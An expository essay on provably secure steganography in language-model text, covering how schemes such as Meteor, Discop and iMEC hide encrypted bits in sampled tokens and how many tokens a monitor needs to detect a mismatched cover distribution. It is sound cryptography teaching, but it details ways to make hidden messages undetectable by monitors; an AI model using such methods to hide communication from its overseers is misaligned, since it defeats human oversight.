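# Why perfectly secure steganography requires the encoder to know the exact cover distribution

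## Hiding a message in text sampled from a language model

Steganography hides a message inside something ordinary so that an onlooker does not notice that a secret message exists. Encryption makes a message unreadable but does not hide that secret communication is taking place. This difference matters where secrecy itself draws attention. In *Meteor*, Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues (2021) consider a state censor who blocks whatever looks encrypted, so that a dissident can only send what reads like everyday text.

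Older methods of hiding a message in text mostly edited existing text, for instance by swapping synonyms. In *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019) instead generated new text with a neural language model and used the message to steer the generation. Approaches of this kind now dominate the field.

A language model defines a probability for every possible text, so "innocent text" can be defined exactly as text sampled from those probabilities. The distribution of innocent texts is called the cover distribution. If texts that carry hidden messages follow exactly the same distribution, no test on the texts can tell the two kinds apart, a property known as perfect security. Keeping the message hidden and recovering it are separate requirements, and they concern different people's computers. The claim that the encoder must know the cover distribution exactly is partly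 right, but it tends to merge the two.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard setting comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 described two accomplices trying to plan an escape from separate prison cells. The warden lets them write to each other but reads every letter. In the version retold in *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, 2009), he throws both into solitary confinement as soon as he spots a code or an encrypted message. So the prisoners need to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary to him.

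The prisoner who writes such a letter is the encoder, the letter is the stegotext, the prisoner who recovers the plan from it is the decoder, and the warden is the monitor. The encoder and decoder agreed on a secret key beforehand. The monitor lacks the key, but it is prudent to assume that the monitor has everything else. Hopper and colleagues assume the monitor knows the hiding method, can look up the probability of any innocent message given the messages before it, and can even choose which secrets the encoder hides. The monitor doesn't know the key or whether the letters contain a hidden message.

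The distribution of each message must be conditioned on the messages before it. Hopper and colleagues illustrate this with numbered network packets. Each packet should carry a number one higher than the last, so a sender who used only odd numbers would look very suspicious, even though each packet would look fine on its own. They therefore define a channel as a probability distribution over whole sequences of messages, which determines the distribution of the next message given the history. A language model likewise defines a distribution over sequences of tokens, which determines the distribution of the next token given the preceding ones.

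### How a language model produces a text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. From the prompt and the text so far it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T=1$ become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T=0.5$. Many systems also truncate the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both methods then scale up the remaining probabilities so that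 they sum to one.

The draw itself needs a random number. In the usual procedure, as Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Discop*, describe it, the tokens lie side by side on the interval from 0 to 1, each with a stretch as long as its probability. A generator supplies a number $r$, uniform between 0 and 1, and the token whose stretch contains $r$ becomes the next token. The program appends it to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the position after it, and so on to the end. The probability of a whole sequence of tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

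$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

### Message bits in the place of random numbers

The procedure works with any source of $r$, as long as $r$ is uniform and fresh each time, so the encoder can supply it. Yan, Yang and Murawaki (2026), in *HiTMS*, describe the change as letting secret bits make the choice that random bits would otherwise make. An ordinary message is far from uniform, so the encoder encrypts it first. Good encryption produces bits that nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish from uniform random bits.

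Kaptchuk and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with five-bit numbers, so $r$ runs from 00000 to 11111. Suppose one word is assigned the numbers from 00000 to 00100 and a second word those from 00101 to 01111. If the next five encrypted bits are 01110, the encoder writes the second word. The decoder runs the same model to reconstruct the ranges. Every number in the second word's range begins with 0, so the decoder recovers one bit. The encoder does the same calculation and continues from the next undelivered bit. If the encoder had written the first word, the decoder would have recovered two bits, because every number in that range begins with 00. Unlikely words tend to carry more of the message than likely ones, and a word that was practically certain carries almost none of it.

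The message bits must be encrypted, because a monitor with the same model could otherwise read them as easily as the decoder. Encrypting the message once is not enough, because some tokens settle no bits, and the encoder would then reuse the same number to choose the next token. In an example from Kaptchuk and colleagues, 90% of the numbers that select a token begin with 0. After seeing that token, the monitor can guess where the next draw will fall, and over enough texts it can detect the bias. Their scheme, Meteor, therefore applies a new mask to the bits for every token.

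In Discop, Ding and colleagues avoid the problem differently. For each token, the encoder generates a pseudorandom number that the decoder can reproduce from the shared key, and shifts it or not depending on the message bit. Suppose the possible next tokens a, b, c and d have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the shared number is $r = 0.2$. To send a 0, the encoder uses 0.2 unchanged, which falls in b's interval (0.1 to 0.3). To send a 1, it adds one half, wrapping around past 1 if needed, and gets 0.7, which falls in d's interval (0.6 to 1). The decoder receives d, knows that $r$ was 0.2, and concludes that the bit was 1. This is the simplest form of the scheme. The full version applies the same shift repeatedly along a binary tree of tokens to fit more bits into each token.

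In both schemes, the decoder must rebuild the encoder's layout of tokens on the interval, so descriptions of these schemes generally list a shared model as a prerequisite.

### What fixes the distribution

A language model with a given name can have more than one distribution, because many things have to stay the same for two computers to produce the same probabilities.

Some of the factors that determine the cover distribution are choices. One is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which change with each new version of the model. Another is the prompt and all the preceding text, because every probability is conditional on them. A monitor who does not know the encoder's prompt will therefore expect a different distribution even from an identical model. The sampling settings also affect the distribution. These include temperature, top-k, top-p and any other rules for turning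 the model's scores into a sampled token.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, belongs on the list because it can divide the text differently from how the encoder's model generated it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* that the encoder sends plain text, since a list of token numbers would look odd to any monitor. If the encoder's model produced "any" and then "thing", the decoder's tokenizer may read the result as the single token "anything". From then on, the decoder conditions on a different sequence of tokens, even with the same model and tokenizer.

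The remaining influences come from arithmetic, and most users never choose them deliberately. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding 0.004 again still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. A language model performs a huge number of such additions, and graphics processors group them differently depending on the chip and the software. *STEALTH* (2026) lists hardware, low-level software routines, numerical precision and quantization (storing the weights in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4) as reasons why the same model can give different results on the same text. Even on one machine, the probabilities can differ depending on whether the model computes them token by token, as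 in generation, or scores the finished text in a single pass.

Qi and colleagues say the encoder and decoder must also share the pseudorandom number generator and the keys. These determine which text is produced on a given occasion, and the decoder may well need them, but they do not change the probability of each text.

### Three distributions and two requirements

Papers on the subject commonly write one symbol for the distribution. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) identifies it with the language model that the two parties share, and Kaptchuk and colleagues assume that the censor has access to the same model as well. Under that assumption there is nothing to tell apart. Once each party runs a separate copy, on separate hardware and perhaps with different settings, there are three distributions to keep track of:

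- The reference distribution, $P_{\text{ref}}$, is the cover distribution as the monitor expects it, usually computed from a reference copy of the model.
- The encoder's distribution, $P_{\text{enc}}$, comes from the copy that writes the stegotext.
- The decoder's distribution, $P_{\text{dec}}$, comes from the copy that the decoder uses to recover the message.

The monitor compares stegotexts with the reference distribution for innocent texts, $P_{\text{ref}}$. If the hiding method adds no distortion of its own, stegotexts follow the encoder's distribution, $P_{\text{enc}}$, so perfect security requires $P_{\text{enc}} = P_{\text{ref}}$. To recover the message, the decoder must use its own distribution, $P_{\text{dec}}$, to reconstruct the encoder's layout of tokens. Most schemes are bit-exact, so the decoder must reproduce the encoder's probabilities to the last bit.

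Neither requirement implies the other. If the encoder and decoder run the same 4-bit copy of a model in exactly the same way, but the monitor expects the full-precision original, the decoder can recover the message even though the texts come from a slightly wrong distribution. If the encoder instead runs the monitor's exact reference copy and the decoder has only a 4-bit version, the message may be lost, but the texts still come from the distribution the monitor expects, because the decoder's computation cannot change a text that has already been sent.

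Part of this separation already appears in Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*. They distinguish the true model of the monitored channel from the encoder's ordinary model, and both of these from the encoder's model with the hiding algorithm switched on. If $P_{\text{steg}}$ is the distribution of the texts that this last one produces, and $d$ is the distance between two distributions, their observation comes to

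$$d(P_{\text{ref}}, P_{\text{steg}}) \le d(P_{\text{ref}}, P_{\text{enc}}) + d(P_{\text{enc}}, P_{\text{steg}})$$

Research on steganography focuses on the last term, the distortion that the hiding algorithm adds. Yan and Murawaki leave the term before it to research on language models. We can therefore prove that a scheme's last term is zero even though the encoder's model differs from what the monitor expects.

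Kaptchuk and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee only makes text with a hidden message indistinguishable from ordinary model output, not from human writing. The method is useful where machine-written text is already unremarkable, and they give news articles as an example.

### Two measures of the gap

Christian Cachin, who gave steganography its information-theoretic definition of security in 1998, measured the gap between cover texts and stegotexts by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over texts $x$ it is

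$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Relative entropy is the average, over texts drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of each text's probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes it. When it is used to measure secrecy, $P$ is the distribution of innocent texts and $Q$ is the distribution of stegotexts.

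The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event, where an event can be any set of texts:

$$d(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that have no text in common.

Suppose each text is a single token, drawn from the four used before. Let the reference distribution give a, b, c and d the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and let the encoder's copy give them 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.45. The tokens a and b contribute nothing to the KL divergence, because their probabilities are the same in both distributions. The other two contribute $0.3\log_2(0.3/0.25) \approx 0.0789$ and $0.4\log_2(0.4/0.45) \approx -0.0680$, for a total of about 0.011 bits. The total variation distance is 0.05, the difference in the probability of d. If a truncation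 setting on the encoder's side instead removed a and scaled up the rest of the reference distribution, the total variation distance would be only 0.1, but the KL divergence would be infinite, because innocent texts would sometimes contain a token that stegotexts never could.

A decoder that runs the reference copy can fail to recover the bit. In the shifting scheme of Ding and colleagues, with the random number $r = 0.07$, the encoder sends a 1 by shifting $r$ to 0.57. In the encoder's layout, c ends at 0.55, so the encoder sends d. In the decoder's layout, c extends to 0.60, so the decoder expects a if the bit is 0 and c if it is 1, and d matches neither. For either value of the bit, one random number in twenty causes such a mismatch. Giving the decoder the encoder's altered copy would eliminate these mismatches, but it would not change the 0.011 bits between the encoder and the monitor's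 reference.

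## What the mathematics says when the encoder samples from the wrong distribution

In the four-token example, the encoder's altered copy produces texts 0.011 bits away from what the monitor expects. That gap is too small to notice from a single token, but a monitor who reads thousands of tokens has a much better chance of detecting it. The mathematics gives an estimate of how many tokens the monitor needs.

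### Cachin's definition

In Cachin's 1998 model, a monitor reads the messages but does not alter them. Let $C$ be the distribution of innocent texts and $S$ the distribution of stegotexts. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) restates the model's definition of security, under which a scheme is $\varepsilon$-secure if $D_{\text{KL}}(C\,\|\,S) < \varepsilon$ and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, call perfect security the counterpart of Shannon's perfect secrecy in cryptography, where a ciphertext reveals nothing about the message even to someone with unlimited computing power.

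When the divergence is zero, no test can distinguish stegotexts from innocent texts better than chance. Any test, whether a human reader or a neural network applies it, divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it lets pass. If innocent texts and stegotexts have the same distribution, the flagged set has the same probability under both. A test that flags 30% of stegotexts therefore also flags 30% of innocent texts, which is no better than flagging 30% of all texts at random. Collecting more texts does not help, because if each stegotext has the right distribution given the texts before it, a thousand stegotexts in a row have the same joint distribution as a thousand innocent ones.

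When the divergence is small but not zero, it limits how well the monitor can do. Filler (2011), in *Imperfect Stegosystems*, derives the limit from the fact that processing a text cannot increase the KL divergence. Reducing a text to a verdict of "innocent" or "stegotext" is a kind of processing, so the verdicts also have a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$. If $\alpha$ is the share of innocent texts that the monitor wrongly flags and $\beta$ is the share of stegotexts that the monitor misses, then

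$$\alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \le \varepsilon$$

The natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. A monitor who never flags an innocent text ($\alpha = 0$) must miss at least a fraction $e^{-\varepsilon}$ of the stegotexts. This minimum is 99% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 5% for $\varepsilon = 3$.

In Cachin's model, the encoder, the decoder and the monitor all know the exact distribution of innocent texts. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues count this assumption among the main limitations of their work, since such knowledge is often unrealistic and the distribution of normal content may shift over time. Filler considers it impossible for either side to obtain the distribution of digital photographs, so nobody can run the theoretically best test on them. Text from a language model is different because a monitor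 with the reference copy and the prompt can calculate the reference probability of any text.

### Perfect security as a coupling

A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution that has those two as its marginals. It can be written as a table of probabilities whose row and column totals are fixed but whose entries can vary. In steganography, the rows are the possible encrypted messages, which are all equally likely, and the columns are the possible texts.

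Here is a coupling of one encrypted bit with the reference distribution over the tokens a, b, c and d:

| | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bit 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |

To send a 0, the encoder picks token a with probability 0.2 and token d with probability 0.8. To send a 1, it picks token b with probability 0.4 and token c with probability 0.6. The decoder can tell the bit from the token. To the monitor, the encrypted bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the four tokens appear in their usual proportions.

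Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that an encoding is perfectly secure if and only if a coupling of this kind induces it. The proof is short. Take any encoding procedure $f$, and multiply the probability $U(x)$ of each encrypted message $x$ by the probability that the encoder turns $x$ into the text $c$. The results fill a table whose row totals are automatically right. The column totals are

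$$\sum_x U(x)\,\Pr[f(x)=c]$$

which is the probability that the monitor sees the text $c$ when the encoder is at work. Perfect security means that this equals $C(c)$ for every text, and that is also the condition for the table to be a coupling of $U$ and $C$.

So the theorem is close to a restatement of the definition, but it is useful for designing schemes. It also allows encodings that are perfectly secure but useless. If both rows of the table were 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, for example, the decoder would learn nothing from the token. A second theorem in the same paper shows that the most informative coupling is the one with the lowest joint entropy. The information that the text carries about the encrypted message is the entropy of the message plus the entropy of the text minus their joint entropy, and perfect security fixes the first two. With the table above, the text carries one full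 bit, which is the maximum.

For real texts the table is too large to write down, since an 80-bit message alone would need $2^{80}$ rows. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' scheme, iMEC, therefore builds the coupling one token at a time. It splits the encrypted message into blocks and tracks what the text so far reveals about each block. At every step it couples the most uncertain block with the distribution of the next token, draws a token, and updates the probabilities for that block. The decoder repeats the calculation and chooses the most probable value of each block.

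Finding the exact minimum-entropy coupling is computationally hard, so iMEC uses an approximation at each step. Sokota, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions*, cite a guarantee that one fast method produces a coupling with entropy at most about 0.53 bits above the minimum. The approximation can reduce the number of bits each token carries, but it does not weaken secrecy, because the row and column totals remain exact. A perfectly secure scheme can still lose part of a message in decoding. Yan and Murawaki list a residual bit error rate among the drawbacks of iMEC, although Schroeder de Witt and colleagues measured it at less than one error in a million bits with their stopping rule.

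### A flawless scheme on the wrong model

The column totals have to come from somewhere, and in practice the encoder takes them from a copy of the model. If that copy is wrong, the scheme builds a valid coupling with the wrong distribution. In the altered copy from the four-token example, a and d add up to 0.55, so the encoder has to use d for both values of the bit:

| | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
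| Bit 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bit 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1 |

Every step of the scheme works as designed, and the monitor sees d 45% of the time instead of 40%.

The same holds for any perfectly secure scheme and any model. If the scheme couples the encrypted message with $P_{\text{enc}}$, its column totals are $P_{\text{enc}}$, so the stegotexts follow $P_{\text{steg}} = P_{\text{enc}}$. Substituting this into the divergence from the reference gives

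$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,P_{\text{steg}}) = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,P_{\text{enc}})$$

This is an equality, so the hiding scheme doesn't change the divergence. Neither the length of the message nor the quality of the encryption affects it. An honest user who samples from the altered copy with ordinary random numbers produces texts with exactly the same divergence, so a monitor who notices it has detected the use of the copy, not the presence of a message. How incriminating that is depends on whether innocent people use the same copy. If many do, the monitor's reference distribution is a poor description of innocent text.

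Schroeder de Witt and colleagues estimated the divergence between iMEC's stegotexts and ordinary output of GPT-2, an early language model, and found it no larger than the rounding error of 64-bit numbers. But GPT-2 supplied both the encoder's distribution and the cover distribution, so the experiment tested the hiding scheme without testing what happens when the two distributions differ.

The theorem requires the column totals to equal $P_{\text{ref}}$, but the encoder does not have to be able to write $P_{\text{ref}}$ down. For example, *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes a perfectly secure scheme for sources whose probabilities are unknown, as long as the encoder knows a limit on how many preceding symbols each symbol depends on.

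### Divergence adds up over tokens

Token probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add, and the log-ratio of a text's probabilities under two models is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Averaging over texts from the reference gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,P_{\text{enc}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P_{\text{ref}}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,P_{\text{enc}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

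Here $x_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over them. The rule holds for any model architecture, because any distribution over sequences is a product of next-token distributions.

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so a mismatch at one position cannot cancel a mismatch at another. But the terms can vary a lot in size. Suppose the encoder uses temperature 0.9 and the reference uses temperature 1. Where two tokens are equally likely, the temperature changes nothing and the term is zero. Where the reference probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the term is about 0.0018 nats. Where they are 0.999 and 0.001, it is only about 0.0002 nats, because the less likely token has little probability to lose. If the average divergence per token is $\delta$, a text of $n$ tokens has a total divergence of $n\delta$.

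### From divergence to text length

If the monitor knows both distributions, its best test is to add up $\ln(P_{\text{ref}}/P_{\text{enc}})$ over all the tokens and flag the text if the sum is too low. On average, the sum rises by $\delta$ per token for innocent text and falls for stegotext.

Stein's lemma, a standard result in statistics, describes how quickly this test improves. The monitor first decides what share of innocent texts it is acceptable to flag by mistake. As the text gets longer, the share of stegotexts that the best test misses then shrinks roughly as

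$$\beta_n \approx e^{-n\delta}$$

The rate of decline is the same whatever share of false alarms the monitor has accepted. Setting the share of missed stegotexts to 5% gives an approximate text length:

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{\delta} \approx \frac{3}{\delta}$$

Take a reference that gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and an encoder whose copy gives them 0.51 and 0.49. For simplicity, let every token in the text be a choice of this kind. The divergence per token is

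$$\delta = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.51} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.49} \approx 0.0002 \text{ nats}$$

and the monitor needs about 15,000 tokens. The number is so large because each token says very little. A single token moves the monitor's sum up or down by about 0.02, while the average drift is only 0.0002. Random swings grow with the square root of the number of tokens, and the drift grows in proportion to it, so the drift catches up with a typical swing only after about 10,000 tokens.

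The estimate of 15,000 is rough, because Stein's lemma applies to very long texts and gives only the exponential rate. By the normal approximation, a monitor who misses 5% of stegotexts at that length also flags about 21% of innocent texts. The monitor needs about 27,000 tokens to bring both error rates down to 5%. Filler's inequality gives a strict lower limit of about 13,000 tokens, because two error rates of 5% require a total divergence of at least 2.65 nats, which this mismatch cannot reach in a shorter text.

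A wrong temperature is easier to detect. Let the reference probabilities be 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, and let the encoder sample at temperature 0.9. This raises both probabilities to the power $1/0.9$ and rescales them, which gives about 0.8235 and 0.1765. The divergence per token is then

$$\delta = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.8235} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1765} \approx 0.0018 \text{ nats}$$

By the same rule, the monitor needs about 1,600 tokens, or about 3,000 to keep both errors at 5%. The largest change in any probability is a little over twice as large as in the previous example, but the monitor needs only about one-ninth as much text. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, and the same change adds more to the divergence when the token is unlikely.

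Both examples are simpler than real text because the monitor sees the same choice repeatedly and can count the outcomes. In real text, nearly every context is new. A monitor who doesn't know how the encoder's copy of the distribution differs from the true one has to look for an overall sign, such as tokens that are more probable on average than they should be, and will generally need more text than these estimates imply.

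### Missing tokens and forbidden tokens

Truncation works differently because it makes some tokens impossible. Suppose that at every step the least likely tokens have a combined probability of 1% under the reference, and the encoder cuts this tail off. A stegotext then never contains a tail token. An innocent text of 300 tokens contains none with probability

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

The monitor can flag every 300-token text that has no tail token. This test catches all the stegotexts and wrongly flags 4.9% of the innocent texts.

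The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,P_{\text{enc}})$ is infinite here, yet the monitor still needs a few hundred tokens. The infinite value means that the monitor misses no stegotexts once the text is long enough to meet the permitted rate of false alarms. The monitor needs more than one token because its evidence is the absence of tail tokens, and innocent texts also go without them for long stretches. A smaller tail requires a longer text. If an encoder with top-p set to 0.9 removed a tenth of the probability at every step, 29 tokens would be enough to bring the rate of false alarms below 5%.

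Now suppose that the reference truncates and the encoder does not. At each step, the encoder has a 1% chance of drawing a token that the reference excludes, and one such token proves that the text did not come from the reference. A monitor who flags only texts that contain such a token never flags an innocent one. A stegotext of 300 tokens again escapes detection with probability 0.049, and half of all stegotexts contain an excluded token within their first 69 tokens.

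In this case the divergence from the reference is finite and small, at $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$ nats per token. But over 300 tokens it adds up to 3.015 nats, and $e^{-3.015} \approx 0.049$ is the lowest miss rate that Filler's inequality allows for a monitor with no false alarms. A single forbidden token is proof only if the monitor knows exactly which tokens the reference allows at that point, which depends on the prompt as well as the settings.

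### Why a fixed mismatch is eventually detectable

If the average divergence per token stays above some fixed positive number, the total divergence grows in proportion to the amount of text. Splitting the text into short messages does not help the encoder, because the monitor can combine the evidence from all of them. Thirty messages of 500 tokens each contain as much evidence about a 0.51/0.49 bias as one text of 15,000 tokens.

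This limits an encoder who wants to keep the total divergence below $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/\delta$ tokens. With the temperature mismatch above and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 54 tokens for the whole correspondence. Hiding fewer bits in each token would not raise the limit, because the mismatch is there even when the text carries no message.

A monitor can become better at detecting the encoder as texts get longer, even if the divergence per token shrinks. Cachin's weaker definition of perfect security for random processes requires only that the divergence divided by the length of the text tend to zero. Wang and Moulin object that the total can still grow without limit, in which case the monitor's probability of error tends to zero. Suppose the encoder's bias in a fair choice falls from 0.01 for a text of 10,000 tokens to 0.0032 for a text of a million. The divergence per token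 falls from 0.0002 to 0.00002 nats, but the total rises from 2 to 20 nats.

### The square-root law

The same sum explains a well-known result about schemes that are not perfectly secure. Most image steganography starts from an ordinary picture and slightly changes some of its pixels, for example by overwriting the lowest binary digit of each chosen pixel's brightness value. Unlike an encoder with the wrong model, the sender can reduce the disturbance by changing fewer pixels.

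Suppose the sender changes a fraction $r$ of the $n$ pixels. With no changes the divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so for small $r$ it grows with the square of $r$ and not with $r$ itself. Written out with a constant $I$, the total divergence is approximately

$$D \approx \frac{n\,r^2 I}{2}$$

The constant is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution reacts to a small increase in the rate of changes. For schemes that change each element independently, Filler and Fridrich (2009), in *Fisher Information Determines Capacity of ε-Secure Steganography*, treat it as a measure of security equivalent to the KL divergence. Keeping the total below $\varepsilon$ requires $r \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon/(nI)}$. The number of changed pixels is then

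$$nr \le \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon n}{I}}$$

If each change carries a fixed number of bits, the safe message length grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. A picture with four times as many pixels can safely hide twice as many bits, so each pixel carries half as much. Filler proves this law under mild assumptions about the pictures and the hiding method. He also reports an experiment, using the changes made by the JPEG scheme F5, that measured the longest message that kept a detector's error rate at a chosen level for images of different sizes. The fitted growth exponents were 0.53 and 0.54, close to the law's 0.5.

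The law does not apply to perfectly secure schemes, because every term in their sum is zero. Wang and Moulin prove, for sources with independent symbols, that such schemes can hide a positive number of bits per symbol however long the text is. A perfectly secure scheme that runs on the wrong model loses this advantage and does worse than the image schemes. A sender who changes pixels can keep hiding more bits in larger pictures as long as the fraction of pixels changed falls, but an encoder with a fixed mismatch can safely generate only a fixed number of tokens.

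### Perfect and computational security

Perfect security holds against a monitor with unlimited computing power. Cryptographers usually settle for computational security, where no efficient test without the key can distinguish stegotext from innocent text with more than a negligible advantage. The advantage is the probability that the test flags a stegotext minus the probability that it flags an innocent text. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the key length. For a monitor that can run any test, the largest possible advantage is the total variation distance between the distributions of stegotext and innocent text.

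In *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, Backes and Cachin develop a computational definition of this kind for monitors who do more than read messages. They show that any scheme meeting it is also a public-key encryption system with the corresponding security against active attacks.

A scheme can be computationally secure even though its KL divergence is infinite. Suppose the encoder uses a 256-bit key to encrypt a million-bit message that the monitor already knows. The key allows at most $2^{256}$ different ciphertexts, out of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ strings of that length. If the texts reveal the ciphertext, most innocent texts correspond to no key, and a monitor who could try every key would notice this. Nobody can try that many keys, so with good encryption the difference is of no practical use. Zero divergence for every possible message requires truly uniform ciphertexts. Schroeder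 de Witt and colleagues give the example of combining the message with a random key of the same length, which the encoder can use only once. A perfectly secure coupling combined with ordinary encryption is therefore only computationally secure.

The computational definition also allows extremely small errors in the probabilities. If the encoder's next-token distribution were always within a total variation distance of $2^{-128}$ of the reference, the monitor's advantage after a billion tokens would still be less than $2^{-98}$.

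The mismatches in the worked examples are far too large for this. A choice sampled at 0.51 instead of 0.5 gives the monitor an advantage of 0.01 from a single token, and a longer key does not reduce it. The monitor also doesn't need much computing power, since counting tokens is enough.

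## How much the encoder must know: probabilities, samples or symmetry

In the worked examples so far, the encoder read a list of token probabilities from its copy of the model, and the list was wrong. But an encoder can produce texts with the right distribution without such a list. For example, a photographer can take as many pictures of a street as she likes, and they will have exactly the distribution of her street pictures, although nobody could state the probability of any one of them.

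"Knowing the cover distribution" can therefore mean at least three things. An encoder with explicit probabilities can compute how likely each next token is after any preceding text. An encoder with sampling access can sample a next token after any preceding text, as many times as it likes, but is not given the probabilities. An encoder that knows only a symmetry receives one ordinary text from the source and knows that certain other texts were exactly as likely, but not how likely they were.

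An encoder that can compute the probabilities can also sample from them, but one that can only sample has to estimate the probabilities. Suppose it counts the tokens in $n$ samples from the four-token example and uses the frequencies as probabilities. For large $n$, the average divergence is about $3/(2n)$ nats per token. After 10,000 samples this is 0.00015 nats, and by the $3/\delta$ rule a monitor needs about 20,000 tokens to detect it. Contexts rarely repeat in real text, so counting doesn't work there and the encoder has to use the samples directly.

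Meteor, Discop and iMEC all work from explicit probabilities. *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling* (Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich, 2006) describes an older family of schemes that also does this, based on data compression. A good compressor turns typical texts into bits that look random, so running it backwards on encrypted bits produces typical texts. These schemes need the exact probability of every possible text. Knowing the probabilities makes encoding efficient. With a language model, one run per token gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and the message can supply much of the randomness used to choose the text.

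### Drawing again until the bit fits

Cachin's 1998 paper also contained a scheme, called rejection sampling, that needs only samples from the cover distribution. A public function assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible token, and the encoder draws tokens until one matches the bit it has to send.

The method distorts the distribution unless the function splits the probability evenly. In the four-token example, suppose the function assigns 0 to a and c, whose combined probability is 0.4, and 1 to b and d. The encrypted bit is 0 half of the time, so a or c appears 50% of the time instead of 40%. The probabilities of a, b, c and d change from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.125, 0.167, 0.375 and 0.333. The divergence is about 0.02 nats per token, which a monitor could detect in roughly 150 tokens. Assigning 0 to a and d would have caused no distortion, but an encoder who doesn't know the probabilities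 cannot tell which assignment splits them evenly.

The bias shrinks if the function applies to longer pieces of text. In research on these schemes, a "document" is the unit that the encoder draws, which may be a token, a sentence or a whole picture. If ten tokens from the example form one document, a randomly chosen function typically misses an even split by about 0.001.

Hopper and colleagues remove the bias altogether with two changes. The function depends on the secret key and on a counter, so the same token gets a fresh bit at every position. The encoder also sends the first token it draws if its bit is right, and otherwise draws a second and sends it whatever its bit is.

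If the keyed function behaves like a series of coin tosses, the first token passes with probability one half, whichever token it is. For any token $x$ with probability $P(x)$, the probability that the encoder sends it is then

$$\tfrac12 P(x) + \tfrac12 P(x) = P(x)$$

The first term covers the cases where $x$ is drawn first and passes. The second covers the cases where the first token fails and $x$ is drawn next. The stegotext has exactly the cover distribution, even though the encoder never learned any of the probabilities.

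The price is that some bits arrive wrong. The first token has the right bit half of the time. When it doesn't, the second token has the right bit half of the time, unless it is the same token again, in which case the bit is wrong again. The probability of a correct bit is therefore

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\Pr[\text{the two draws differ}]$$

The probability that the bit is right is close to three quarters when repeats are rare. In the four-token example, two draws give the same token 30% of the time, so the probability is 0.675. Hopper and colleagues have the encoder send each bit many times and the decoder take the majority. With a success rate of 0.675, the encoder needs about 20 tokens to send one bit with 95% reliability.

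The decoder applies the keyed function to each token it receives and keeps a count. It needs the key, the counter and the text, but not a model. The security proof by Hopper and colleagues holds even though the monitor can look up exact probabilities and the encoder cannot.

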